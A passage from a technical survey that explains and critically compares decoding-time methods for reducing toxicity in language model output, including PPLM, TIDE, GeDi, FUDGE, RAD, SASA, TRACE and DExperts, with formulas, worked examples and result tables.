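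Dathathri and colleagues also tried weighted decoding, which leaves the cache unchanged and multiplies token probabilities by the attribute model's score. Annotators judged 35.7% of its texts to be on topic, against 47.8% for PPLM, and 18.9% to have the wanted sentiment, against 61.1%. These results don't support the researchers' general conclusion that changing internal states works better than reweighting the output. PPLM had the benefit of ranking in these comparisons, and the researchers themselves call weighted decoding a weak baseline. Its topic version raised the probability only of words on the list, not of related words missing from it.

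### The detoxification test

For toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained the single-layer classifier on comments from a public Jigsaw competition and steered GPT-2 away from text the classifier rated as toxic. They made ten updates per token with a step size of 0.02 and used no ranking. Four volunteers labelled 50 texts per prompt, with and without steering, as toxic or not.

Ten of the prompts were adversarial triggers, nonsensical strings of words that an earlier attack had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. With these prompts, the unsteered model produced 318 toxic texts out of 500, or 63.6%. PPLM reduced the number to 23, or 4.6%, and it dropped sharply for every trigger.

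The other three prompts were single words naming a group of people. The number of toxic texts out of 50 fell from five to three for "Asians" and from six to two for "Jews", but rose from four to five for "Blacks". None of these changes was statistically significant. The combined total fell from 15 to 10 out of 150, which could easily be chance. The paper says that PPLM works well on both kinds of prompt, but its data support this only for the triggers.

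The test was too small to show that PPLM fails on ordinary prompts. With 50 texts in each group, even a fall from five toxic texts to two would not have been significant. Triggers might also be unusually easy to defeat, because an attacker tunes each one to the exact computations of one model. A modest change to the cache may therefore disrupt a trigger even if the change has little to do with toxicity. Dathathri and colleagues could have checked this by making edits of the same size to the cache in random directions.

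### Gradient methods after PPLM

PPLM fixes each token before generating the next, so it can't go back and replace a word that turns out to begin an insult. Later methods revise a whole passage at once. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022) describes MuCoLa, which represents a draft as a series of embeddings and moves all of them along the gradient of a combined score for fluency and the desired attributes. It adds random noise at each step so that repeated runs produce different texts, and at the end it replaces each embedding with the nearest token. The attribute model can therefore score a complete draft instead of an unfinished sentence, but each revision requires a backward pass, and the reader sees no text until the last revision is finished.

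Liang and colleagues describe BOLT, which still adjusts each decoding step but learns corrections to the logits by gradient descent. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a reward, a score for how desirable the text is, to guide changes to a model's internal representations during generation.

### TIDE: estimating a gradient from trial completions

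A backward pass requires software that can differentiate both the language model and the classifier. TIDE (Test-Time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings) only needs to run the model forward and score its output, so the scorer can be any toxicity classifier that returns a number, including one on another company's servers.

TIDE adjusts the embeddings of the prompt. Let X be those embeddings, f(X) the completion the model writes from them, and h the toxicity score of the completion. TIDE draws N random perturbations U₁ to U_N from a normal distribution, adds each to the embeddings in turn, and has the model write a completion each time. It then estimates the gradient as

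g = (1/N) · Σᵢ [h(f(X + μUᵢ)) − h(f(X))] / μ · Uᵢ

where μ sets the size of the perturbations. Suppose the original completion scores 0.70, μ is 0.1, and two perturbations lead to completions scoring 0.60 and 0.75. The first perturbation gets a weight of −1.0 and the second a weight of +0.5. The estimate g points in the direction of rising toxicity, so TIDE takes a step of fixed length the opposite way, towards the first perturbation and away from the second.

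After each step the model writes a new completion. TIDE repeats the procedure up to ten times, stopping once a completion scores below 0.5. It also limits the angle between the new and original embeddings. A tighter limit makes the text more fluent but also more toxic.

Converting TIDE's adjusted embeddings back into words recovered the original prompt exactly in every trial. The changes are too small to turn one token into another, but they still alter what the model writes. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) also builds on the finding that input embeddings can steer a model's behaviour.

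The developers present TIDE as a step towards controlling black-box models, whose internals are hidden from the operator. However, TIDE must submit embeddings to the model, so it cannot work through an interface that accepts only text.

### TIDE compared with other methods

The main test used the 1,199 prompts that *RealToxicityPrompts* marks as challenging. Each model generated three completions per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, and Perspective scored them. The table compares TIDE with RAD, which adjusts the scores of candidate tokens, at the RAD setting whose perplexity was closest to TIDE's. Toxicity is the expected maximum over the three completions, so the values are not comparable with those computed over 25 completions. Each model's perplexity is measured with a larger model of the same family and is comparable only within a row.

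| Model | Toxicity: unmodified | RAD | TIDE | Perplexity: unmodified | RAD | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

TIDE lowered toxicity on all four models. Its advantage over RAD was large on Qwen3-4B and negligible on Llama 3.1-8B, the biggest model tested. TIDE raised perplexity by about a third or more on every model except Qwen3-4B.

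The developers also tested other methods on GPT-2 Large. DeStein, which shifts activations, reached a lower toxicity of 0.12, but its perplexity was 8.7. Toxification Reversal, another activation method, scored 0.33, and GeDi, which steers with a small language model, scored 0.30. Both had higher perplexity than TIDE. DExperts, which uses a pair of small models, only reduced toxicity to 0.53, and SASA, which adjusts token scores as RAD does, had almost no effect.

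The low temperature helps explain SASA's result. At 0.1, nearly all the probability falls on the top-ranked token, so a control changes the text only if it changes which token ranks first. SASA's developers give this explanation for their method, and it may apply to DExperts too. These results provide little evidence about how either method performs at the higher temperatures researchers usually use to test it.

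TIDE also had an advantage in the test because Perspective both guided its search and scored the results. TIDE stopped searching as soon as a completion scored below 0.5, the same cut-off that defines toxicity probability. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE and a stronger RAD setting had almost the same expected maximum toxicity, 0.156 and 0.159, but their toxicity probabilities were 0.3% and 6.6%. Much of that gap is probably due to the shared cut-off.

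To check for this overlap, the developers graded the same completions with Detoxify. TIDE still scored lower than RAD on all four models, though its lead shrank from 0.053 to 0.007 on GPT-2 Large and stayed large on Qwen3-4B. The reduction in toxicity is therefore not just an artefact of Perspective, but TIDE's ranking above RAD is secure only for some models. Detoxify's training data also come from Jigsaw, so it is a less independent check than it appears.

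### What TIDE costs

Each round of TIDE requires one completion from the current embeddings and one from each perturbation. TIDE used 16 perturbations for Llama 3.1-8B and eight for the other models, so each round took 17 or nine completions, respectively. Multiplying the completions per round by the average number of rounds gives the approximate number of completions per prompt. The times are averages per prompt, and the RAD times come from a single setting.

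| Model | Completions per round | Average rounds | Completions per prompt | TIDE time | RAD time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 17 | 3.15 | 54 | 9.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 9 | 1.63 | 15 | 2.9 s | 1.2 s |
| Gemma 2-2B | 9 | 2.40 | 22 | 4.5 s | 1.2 s |
| GPT-2 Large | 9 | 3.17 | 29 | 4.4 s | 0.6 s |

The time grows more slowly than the number of completions because the software generates all those in a round together. Half of the prompts on Llama 3.1-8B took 3.25 seconds or less, and a minority of difficult ones raised the average. Harmless prompts also require extra computation, because TIDE checks the score only after its first step and so always runs at least one round. On BOLD, a set of 23,679 mostly innocuous prompts, Llama 3.1-8B produced a toxic completion for 0.3% of them without any control, but TIDE still generated 17 completions for each.

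The low temperature is deliberate. At 0.1, the model writes nearly the same completion each time, so a change in score usually reflects the perturbation. At a temperature of 1, the change may only reflect random variation in sampling, so the developers averaged the scores of eight completions for every measurement, which requires 72 completions per round. They tested this version on Qwen3-4B and GPT-2 Large with 25 final completions per prompt.

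On Qwen3-4B, TIDE cut expected maximum toxicity from 0.59 to 0.23 with little change in perplexity, while RAD reached only 0.48 at its strongest setting. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE scored 0.32 with a perplexity of 14.0 and RAD scored 0.37 with 12.2, so neither was clearly better. TIDE's toxicity probability was zero on both models: none of the roughly 30,000 completions per model scored as toxic. This result is surprising and needs independent replication, because even when eight completions average below 0.5, some of the next 25 could still score above 0.5.

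It's also unclear how much TIDE's gradient estimate contributes to its success. A 12-token prompt for Llama 3.1-8B has 49,152 embedding values, and 16 random perturbations explore very few of the possible directions. Even for a smooth score, an estimate from so few samples would typically be about 89 degrees from the true gradient. The developers suggest that detoxification needs only a rough direction. TIDE may instead work partly by trial and error, changing the input slightly until the model happens to write something acceptable. Their comparison has no baseline that generates the same number of ordinary completions and keeps the least toxic, even though PPLM's sentiment test showed that simple ranking can match a gradient.

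## Scoring candidate tokens with a classifier or reward model

PPLM and TIDE change the numbers that feed into the model's next prediction. A more direct approach leaves those numbers alone and uses Bayes' rule to reweight the resulting token probabilities. This takes a lot of computation with an ordinary classifier, which scores one text at a time and so has to run once for every candidate token. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token continuation requires about a million runs. Classifiers such as BERT, which read text in both directions, need even more computation because adding a word at the end changes their representation of every earlier word.

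### GeDi: two predictions for the whole vocabulary

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid the repeated runs by using a small language model as the classifier. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 of 345 million parameters on comments, each preceded by a control code that marked it as toxic or non-toxic. At every step, this small model runs once with each code, and each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If both classes are equally common, the first token of a text has the class probability

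p(non-toxic | token) = p(token | non-toxic) / [p(token | non-toxic) + p(token | toxic)]

Suppose the small model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.02 with the non-toxic code and 0.18 with the toxic code. The probability of the non-toxic class is then 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.10. If "loud" has probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, its non-toxic probability is 0.90. Two runs of the small model and this arithmetic replace 50,000 classifier runs.

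For later tokens, GeDi compares the probabilities of the whole text so far:

P(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(c) · P(x₁…xₜ | c)^(α/t) / Σ P(c′) · P(x₁…xₜ | c′)^(α/t)

Here c is the wanted class, the sum covers both classes, and α is a scale learned in training. Without the exponent α/t, this would be Bayes' rule. Dividing by the number of tokens t keeps the evidence from accumulating as the text grows. Krause and colleagues found this more reliable for texts of varying length.

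GeDi then raises the class probability to a power ω, its control strength, and multiplies it by the frozen model's probability:

P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, c) ∝ P_LM(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · P(c | x₁…xₜ)^ω

The table shows how the exponent changes the result for three candidate tokens.

| Token | Original probability | Class probability | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
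| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.92 |

At ω = 2 the control has almost eliminated A, but it has also nearly tripled the probability of C, the least likely token under the frozen model. Most of this increase is C's share of the probability that A lost, since removing A alone would raise C to 0.25. Raising the exponent also shifts probability from B to C because their class probabilities differ by 0.1, a difference that could easily be classifier error.

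Krause and colleagues set ω to 30, but the division by t makes this less extreme than it looks in the table. Suppose "stupid", which is nine times as likely in toxic text, is the 20th token of an otherwise neutral text. With α = 1, its class probability is 0.47, compared with 0.50 for a neutral word, and raising both to the 30th power reduces its weight to 18% of the neutral word's. Without the division by t, its class probability would be 0.10 and its relative weight about 10⁻²¹.

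GeDi also removes some candidates. It ranks them by class probability and keeps tokens from the top until their reweighted probabilities add up to at least 0.2. It also keeps any other token with a class probability above 0.8. In the example with ω = 2, only C would remain, since its reweighted probability is already 0.29 and B's class probability doesn't exceed 0.8.

### Training and testing GeDi

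A language model trained only to predict text often makes a mediocre classifier. Krause and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

L = λ · L_g + (1 − λ) · L_d

L_g is the usual language-modelling loss, computed with the correct control code. L_d is the average of −log P(c | x) for the correct class, so it falls as the model classifies complete texts better. A lower λ improved classification but made the small model worse at predicting text.

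For the toxicity test, the researchers steered GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on prompts cut from toxic comments. Human raters scored 100 texts per version for toxicity from 1 to 3 and for linguistic quality from 1 to 4.

| Version | Toxicity | Linguistic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GeDi, λ = 1 (language-modelling loss only) | 1.13 | 3.25 |
| GeDi, λ = 0.6 | 1.17 | 3.44 |

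GeDi made the text less toxic both with and without the classification loss. Adding the loss didn't reduce toxicity further, though quality was higher with it. All versions always chose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, so the test doesn't show how well GeDi preserves quality with random sampling.

The λ = 0.6 version initially tended to stop mid-sentence, because ending a text early removed the chance that it would later turn toxic and so gave it a high non-toxic score. Krause and colleagues reduced this advantage by setting the prior probability of "non-toxic" to about 0.88. Too many tokens would then have passed the filter at its original threshold of 0.8, so they raised the threshold to 0.97.

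Comparing two control codes also cancels out whatever the two classes share. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both its positive and negative codes, so the word gains little from the comparison. Krause and colleagues tested this by using the openings of book chapters as prompts. Raters thought that 55% to 61% of the positive continuations resembled film reviews when the review-trained model generated them itself, compared with 2% when it guided GPT-2 XL.

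GeDi was also far faster than PPLM. When generating 256-token texts, GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token without steering, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM at ten updates per token, or about 15 seconds, 24 seconds and 13 minutes per text.

### FUDGE: predicting how the text will end

The attribute model has to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have the attribute. A classifier trained only on complete comments may miss that "You are such" leads to an insult more often than "You are very". Once the language model has generated "such", the control may have few good candidates left to promote. GeDi's class probability is in principle a prediction about the finished text, since its small model learns how toxic comments begin as well as how they end.

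*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict a finished text's label from its opening. It turns each training text into many examples, one for every opening, and gives each the label of the finished text. If 70 of 100 training texts that begin "You are such" turn out toxic, the best prediction for that opening is a 70% chance of toxicity, even though the opening is harmless. During generation, FUDGE multiplies the frozen model's probabilities by the classifier's, with no added exponent. To limit computation, it scores only the 200 most probable tokens.

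The forecast reflects how the training texts ended, so it can be wrong if the frozen model tends to finish texts differently. Yang and Klein avoided this problem in two of their tests by training the classifier on 10 million passages written by the model they were steering. A toxicity classifier trained on online comments can still have this problem.

Yang and Klein tested poetry, topic control and formal translation, but not toxicity. The poetry test shows most clearly why a forecast matters. The model had to complete a couplet with a line of iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence, so it had to prepare for the final word several words earlier. FUDGE succeeded on 44% of 154 couplets, a fine-tuned model on 21%, and PPLM and the unsteered model on none. PPLM's failure is weak evidence against gradient steering because its classifiers were very poor at recognising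 metre and rhyme. The automatic checker was also narrow, passing only 45% of Shakespeare's lines.

Human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's. FUDGE generated all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. In a separate comparison, a rule that only raised the logits of listed topic words scored 49%, compared with 75% for FUDGE, and its fluency was 2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.21. The rule often repeated the listed words. It also had no trained classifier, so forecasting may not account for all of FUDGE's lead.

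### RAD: a small reward model with a cache

Deng and Raffel (2023) apply a similar idea to toxicity in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD). RAD uses a reward model to score, from 0 to 1, how well a text matches the desired attribute. They built the reward model from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and trained it on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity.

RAD's reward model processes text only from left to right, so adding a candidate token doesn't change its representation of earlier tokens. RAD stores that representation and processes only the new token. Scoring 20 candidates at each of 20 steps therefore requires processing 400 tokens, compared with 4,200 if the model reprocessed the generated text for each candidate.

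Like FUDGE's classifier, the reward model learns to predict the finished text's rating r̂ from every opening. Its loss for a text of l tokens is

L = Σₜ t · (rₜ − r̂)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where rₜ is the prediction after t tokens. Later predictions count for more. In a ten-token text, the last one has 18% of the total weight and the first has 2%, presumably because a single word says little about how a comment will end.

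At each step, RAD keeps the k most probable tokens and adds their rewards ρ, multiplied by the control strength β, to their logits z:

new probabilities = softmax(z + βρ)

RAD multiplies each token's probability by exp(βρ), so how strongly it favours one token over another depends on the difference between their rewards. If two tokens have rewards of 0.99 and 0.90, plain Bayesian weighting would favour the first by a factor of 1.1. RAD favours it by a factor of 2.5 at β = 10 and about 8,100 at β = 100. At high strengths, small errors in the reward can therefore determine which token the model writes.

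Deng and Raffel tested RAD with GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion parameters) on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The table gives the results for k = 20, with 25 continuations per prompt.

| Setting | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.384 | 25.7% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| β = 10 | 0.265 | 7.6% | 12.5 | 0.81 |
| β = 50 | 0.183 | 1.4% | 13.1 | 0.81 |
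| β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.76 |

Up to β = 100, toxicity falls sharply with only a small rise in perplexity. At β = 300, perplexity climbs and variety drops. The results do not include a version with k = 20 and no reward, so some of the improvement at β = 10 could come from limiting the choice to 20 tokens. Considering more candidates (k = 50) at β = 100 leaves toxicity almost unchanged at 0.146 but raises perplexity to 19.0.

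Deng and Raffel also used the same reward model to steer LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, which are unusually large for this literature. At β = 100, steering reduced the 65-billion-parameter model's toxicity probability from 21.5% to 8.1%, a much smaller drop than for GPT-2 Large. Results were similar for the smaller LLaMA models, so model size probably doesn't explain the difference. Deng and Raffel suspect the cause is LLaMA's vocabulary, which divides words into different tokens from those the reward model learned and can therefore distort its scores. They recommend building the reward model from a small member of the frozen model's own family.

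### SASA: using the frozen model as its own scorer

SASA, described by Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, needs no second transformer. It fits a linear classifier to the frozen model's own embedding of a text, taken at the last token. To set it up, the researchers ran the model on labelled comments and computed the average embedding of the non-toxic comments, μ₁, the average for the toxic ones, μ₂, and a covariance matrix Σ describing the spread around these averages. The classifier then follows directly, without gradient training:

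w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2, b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

margin = wᵀ(g − b) / ‖w‖

The vector g is the embedding of the text being scored. The margin measures how far g lies from the boundary between the two classes, with positive values on the non-toxic side. For example, suppose μ₁ = (2, 0), μ₂ = (0, 0) and the spread is equal in all directions. The boundary is then the vertical line through (1, 0), and a text embedded at (1.5, 3) has a margin of 0.5.

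At each step, SASA computes the margin of the text with each candidate added. A softmax turns these margins into numbers π that sum to 1, and SASA adds β · π to the logits. Ko and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution p is the best solution to a specific trade-off, maximising

Σᵢ pᵢπᵢ − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ original distribution)

The proof shows that no other distribution better balances the classifier's score against closeness to the original model at that step. The classifier may still misjudge toxicity, and the best choice at each step may not produce the best finished text.

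SASA was trained on complete comments, so unlike FUDGE and RAD it did not explicitly learn to forecast from partial text. The frozen model's embeddings may still contain some information about how the text will continue, because the model uses them to predict what comes next. Ko and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its average rating was above zero, so comments that few annotators found toxic also shaped the boundary.

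The table compares SASA with RAD on Llama 2 7B, a base model. The first set of prompts is non-toxic, and the second is the challenging subset of *RealToxicityPrompts*.

| Prompts | Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | Unsteered | 0.323 | 5.14 |
| Non-toxic | RAD, β = 500 | 0.143 | 6.41 |
| Non-toxic | SASA, β = 100 | 0.146 | 7.34 |
| Non-toxic | SASA, β = 500 | 0.101 | 7.59 |
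| Challenging | Unsteered | 0.870 | 5.28 |
| Challenging | RAD, β = 300 | 0.550 | 6.86 |
| Challenging | SASA, β = 50 | 0.624 | 6.75 |
| Challenging | RAD, β = 500 | 0.481 | 7.33 |
| Challenging | SASA, β = 500 | 0.426 | 7.20 |

On the non-toxic prompts, RAD reached the same toxicity as SASA with lower perplexity. SASA's lowest toxicity was below RAD's, but the researchers did not test RAD above β = 500. On the challenging prompts, RAD had the better trade-off at moderate strengths and SASA at the highest. The paper emphasises this last comparison, which makes SASA's advantage look more general than the full results suggest. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), which introduced TIDE, also found that SASA had almost no effect at a temperature of 0.1.

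SASA worked better on an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the challenging prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.727 to 0.234, and toxicity probability fell from 89% to 17%. Ko and colleagues suggest that safety training makes toxicity easier to detect in the model's embeddings. Safety training may also give the model more harmless continuations to choose from. The paper reports no perplexity for this test, so the effect on fluency is unclear.

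Adding a ban on 403 offensive words to SASA at its highest strength reduced Llama 2's expected maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts from 0.426 to 0.178, but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. Much of what Perspective still scored as toxic with SASA alone must therefore have involved words that an ordinary blocklist would catch.

### Calculating over possible futures

FUDGE and RAD learn their forecasts from labelled examples. Another option is to calculate the forecast by averaging over every way the text could continue. A large language model has far too many possible continuations for this, but the calculation is feasible with a hidden Markov model, which generates text by moving between hidden states. Each state has fixed probabilities for the next state and for the token it produces, and earlier words influence the future only through the current state.

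Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, train a hidden Markov model to imitate the frozen model. They pair it with a simple classifier that gives each token x a weight w(x) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to get the probability that a text is non-toxic. Let Bₜ(z) be the expected product of all weights still to come after token t, when the hidden state is z. TRACE computes it backwards from the end of the text, where B = 1:

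Bₜ(z) = Σ over z′ of p(z′ | z) · W(z′) · Bₜ₊₁(z′)

W(z′) is the average weight of the tokens that state z′ produces. Suppose a model has two states, "calm" with W = 1 and "hostile" with W = 0.5. The calm state persists with probability 0.9 and the hostile state with probability 0.7. With one token left, B is 0.95 for the calm state and 0.65 for the hostile one. With two tokens left, the values are about 0.89 and 0.51.

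Suppose "very" leaves a 10% chance of the hostile state and "such" leaves a 60% chance, with two tokens left to generate. The forecasts are 0.85 for "very" and 0.66 for "such", so TRACE favours "very" even if both words have a weight of 1. TRACE can compute all the B values before generation begins and reuse them for any prompt, because they depend only on the hidden state and the number of tokens left.

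The calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model, but that model only approximates the frozen one. The classifier is crude, since it gives a word the same weight in every context. Weng and colleagues still report lower toxicity than GeDi and FUDGE, with only about 10% more time per token. Changing the attribute requires a new set of token weights, which the team trained in about three seconds for each of 76 fictional characters whose style they imitated.

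Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, found that ordinary hidden Markov models capture little of the context. Words such as "season" and "game" should be more likely after "they fired the coach after just one" than after "they fired the employee after just one", but the hidden Markov model's predictions hardly changed. Their method, LTLA, estimates the current hidden state from the frozen model's embedding of the text and still uses the hidden Markov model to predict what follows. The B values can still be computed in advance because only the estimate of the current state depends on the text.

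This change reduced the perplexity of the predicted continuations by 10% to 15%, and by 60% for the next token alone. In a detoxification test, LTLA cut toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015 and added 14% to generation time. The paper calls these figures average toxicity, but the first matches the toxicity probability in its detailed results. RAD achieved a similar reduction, from 0.257 to 0.014 at β = 50. The comparison is rough because the tests took place about two years apart, but it does not suggest that exact calculation has a large advantage over a trained forecast.

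Sequential Monte Carlo instead samples several drafts in parallel, scores them as they grow, and regularly replaces weak drafts with copies of stronger ones. If four drafts have scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the next round will contain on average 1.8 copies of each strong draft and 0.2 of each weak one. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes a version that uses "twist functions" to score partial drafts by how promising their continuations are. Without these forecasts, the method could copy a draft just before it turns into an insult. Computation grows with the number of drafts, and after repeated copying many of them may share the same opening.

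### Generating several texts and keeping the best

All these methods should be compared with a much simpler one, which is to generate several complete texts and return the one a classifier rates least toxic. The classifier scores finished texts, so it doesn't have to predict how a partial text will turn out. It also runs only once per text, so the operator can use a larger and more accurate classifier. The table shows the overhead of controlling individual tokens, which can be compared with that of generating extra texts.

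| Method | Frozen model | Cost relative to unsteered generation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM, ten updates | GPT-2 XL | 52× | Measured time |
| GeDi | GPT-2 XL | 1.6× | Measured time |
| RAD | GPT-2 Large | 3.4× | Estimated operations |
| RAD, no cache | GPT-2 Large | 2.6× | Measured time |
| RAD, no cache | Llama 2 7B | 1.9× | Measured time |
| RAD | LLaMA 65B | 1.03× | Estimated operations |
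| SASA | GPT-2 Large | 1.4× | Measured time |
| SASA | Llama 2 7B | 1.07× | Measured time |
| TRACE | GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2B | 1.1× | Measured time |

Operation counts and measured times can differ widely. RAD ran faster without its cache than the estimate with the cache implies, probably because GPUs process many candidates at once. SASA's figure for Llama 2 is surprisingly low given that its formula requires the frozen model to process every candidate. Deng and Raffel's estimate of 4× for PPLM is lower than the measured time suggests, but they counted one update per token instead of ten.

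With GPT-2 Large, RAD's estimated computation would be enough to generate three complete texts. With a 65-billion-parameter model, it wouldn't be enough to generate two, so scoring tokens becomes more attractive as the frozen model grows. Sampling complete texts can take less computation if it stops at the first acceptable one, which is called rejection sampling. If a share q of texts is toxic and the classifier is perfect, rejection sampling needs 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, or about 1.05 when q is 5% and ten when q is 90%. Yang and Klein warn that rejection sampling may be highly inefficient, which is true for rare attributes such as a correct rhyming couplet, but non-toxic text is usually common.

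Deng and Raffel report a toxicity probability of 25.7% for unsteered GPT-2 Large, which would mean that about 1.2% of continuations were toxic if every prompt carried the same risk. Resampling whenever a classifier flagged a continuation would reduce toxicity probability to about 3% if the classifier caught 90% of the toxic ones, with barely more than one attempt per continuation. RAD reached 1.4% at β = 50, but with far more computation on a model of this size. Some prompts are much riskier than others, however, and repeated sampling would work less well on those.

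Rejection sampling with a perfect classifier produces exactly the distribution p(x | a) that the other methods approximate. Keeping the best of n samples does not produce this distribution, but it can raise a text's probability by at most a factor of n, because a text must be among the n samples to be returned. Controls on individual tokens have no such limit. Tripling the probability of one token, as in the example with ω = 2, may be harmless, but doing this for 20 tokens in a row makes that sequence about 3.5 billion times more likely.

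The tests of GeDi, FUDGE and RAD did not compare them with generating and ranking ordinary texts using the same amount of computation, so it is unclear how much better they are than that simpler method on prompts of moderate risk. Scoring tokens has clearer advantages when nearly every continuation is toxic, when the reader must see words as they are generated, or when the text is long. If each of 20 sentences has a 5% chance of being toxic, only 36% of complete texts are clean, and rejecting whole texts means generating about 56 sentences for each clean text. Checking each sentence before starting the next reduces the total to about 21, although these checks can still miss a passage that is heading towards abuse.

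## Combining a model with experts and anti-experts

GeDi converts the predictions of a small language model into the probability that a text is non-toxic. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) trains one small model on wanted text and another on unwanted text. It skips GeDi's conversion and adds the difference between the two models' logits directly to the frozen model's logits.

### How the three models combine

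The expert is a language model fine-tuned on non-toxic comments, and the anti-expert is one fine-tuned on toxic comments. At each step, all three models read the text so far and give every token a logit. With z for the frozen model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, DExperts samples from

new probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here α is the control strength, and a negative value steers towards toxic text. Since the softmax turns sums of logits into products of probabilities, the same rule is

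new probability ∝ P · (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

A token's score therefore rises if the token is more common in non-toxic comments than in toxic ones, and falls if it is less common. Suppose the text so far is "My neighbour is so" and there are three possible next words.

| Token | Frozen model's logit | Expert's logit | Anti-expert's logit | Original probability | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
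| stupid | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| loud | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The expert's logit minus the anti-expert's is −1.5 for "stupid" and 0.5 for both "loud" and "kind", so "loud" stays 2.7 times as likely as "kind" at every strength. As with GeDi's two control codes, whatever the expert and anti-expert have in common cancels out, which is why Liu and colleagues trained both on comments from the same source.

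GeDi turns the same ratio, r = P⁺/P⁻, into a weight of r/(1 + r) for the first token of a text, which can never exceed 1. A token nine times as common in non-toxic text as in toxic text gets a weight of 0.9, only 1.8 times the 0.5 of a neutral token. DExperts at α = 1 multiplies that token's probability relative to a neutral one by nine. GeDi therefore mostly penalises bad tokens, while DExperts also rewards good ones.

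An unbounded reward is risky for rare tokens. Suppose the frozen model gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in a million, the expert gives it one in ten thousand, and the anti-expert one in ten million. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1,000, so at α = 2 the token's weight rises a millionfold to 1.0, higher than any sensible word's. Liu and colleagues prevent this by setting the logits of all tokens outside the nucleus of the frozen model's distribution to minus infinity before adding the scaled difference between the expert and anti-expert logits. The small models can then change the ranking of tokens within the nucleus but can't restore any that were excluded.

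### The detoxification experiment

Liu and colleagues trained both models on comments from a Jigsaw competition. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. They then steered GPT-2 Large at α = 2 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. They used GPT-2 XL to measure perplexity.

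| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert on its own | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 |
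| DExperts, medium experts | 0.307 | 12.5% | 32.5 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

DExperts had the lowest toxicity, and with medium or large experts its perplexity was close to that of DAPT, which retrains the whole model. Experts of 124 million parameters reduced toxicity as much as experts of 774 million, but with somewhat higher perplexity. Most of the reduction in toxicity comes from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert, because the expert does little by itself. A model trained only on clean comments still wrote toxic text for 46% of the prompts.

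PPLM, the gradient method, had almost no effect, even with a step size ten times the one Dathathri and colleagues had used for toxicity. Liu and colleagues chose that step size after a search that used only 20 prompts, so a better setting may exist. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier findings, where PPLM worked against adversarial triggers but showed no clear benefit on ordinary prompts.

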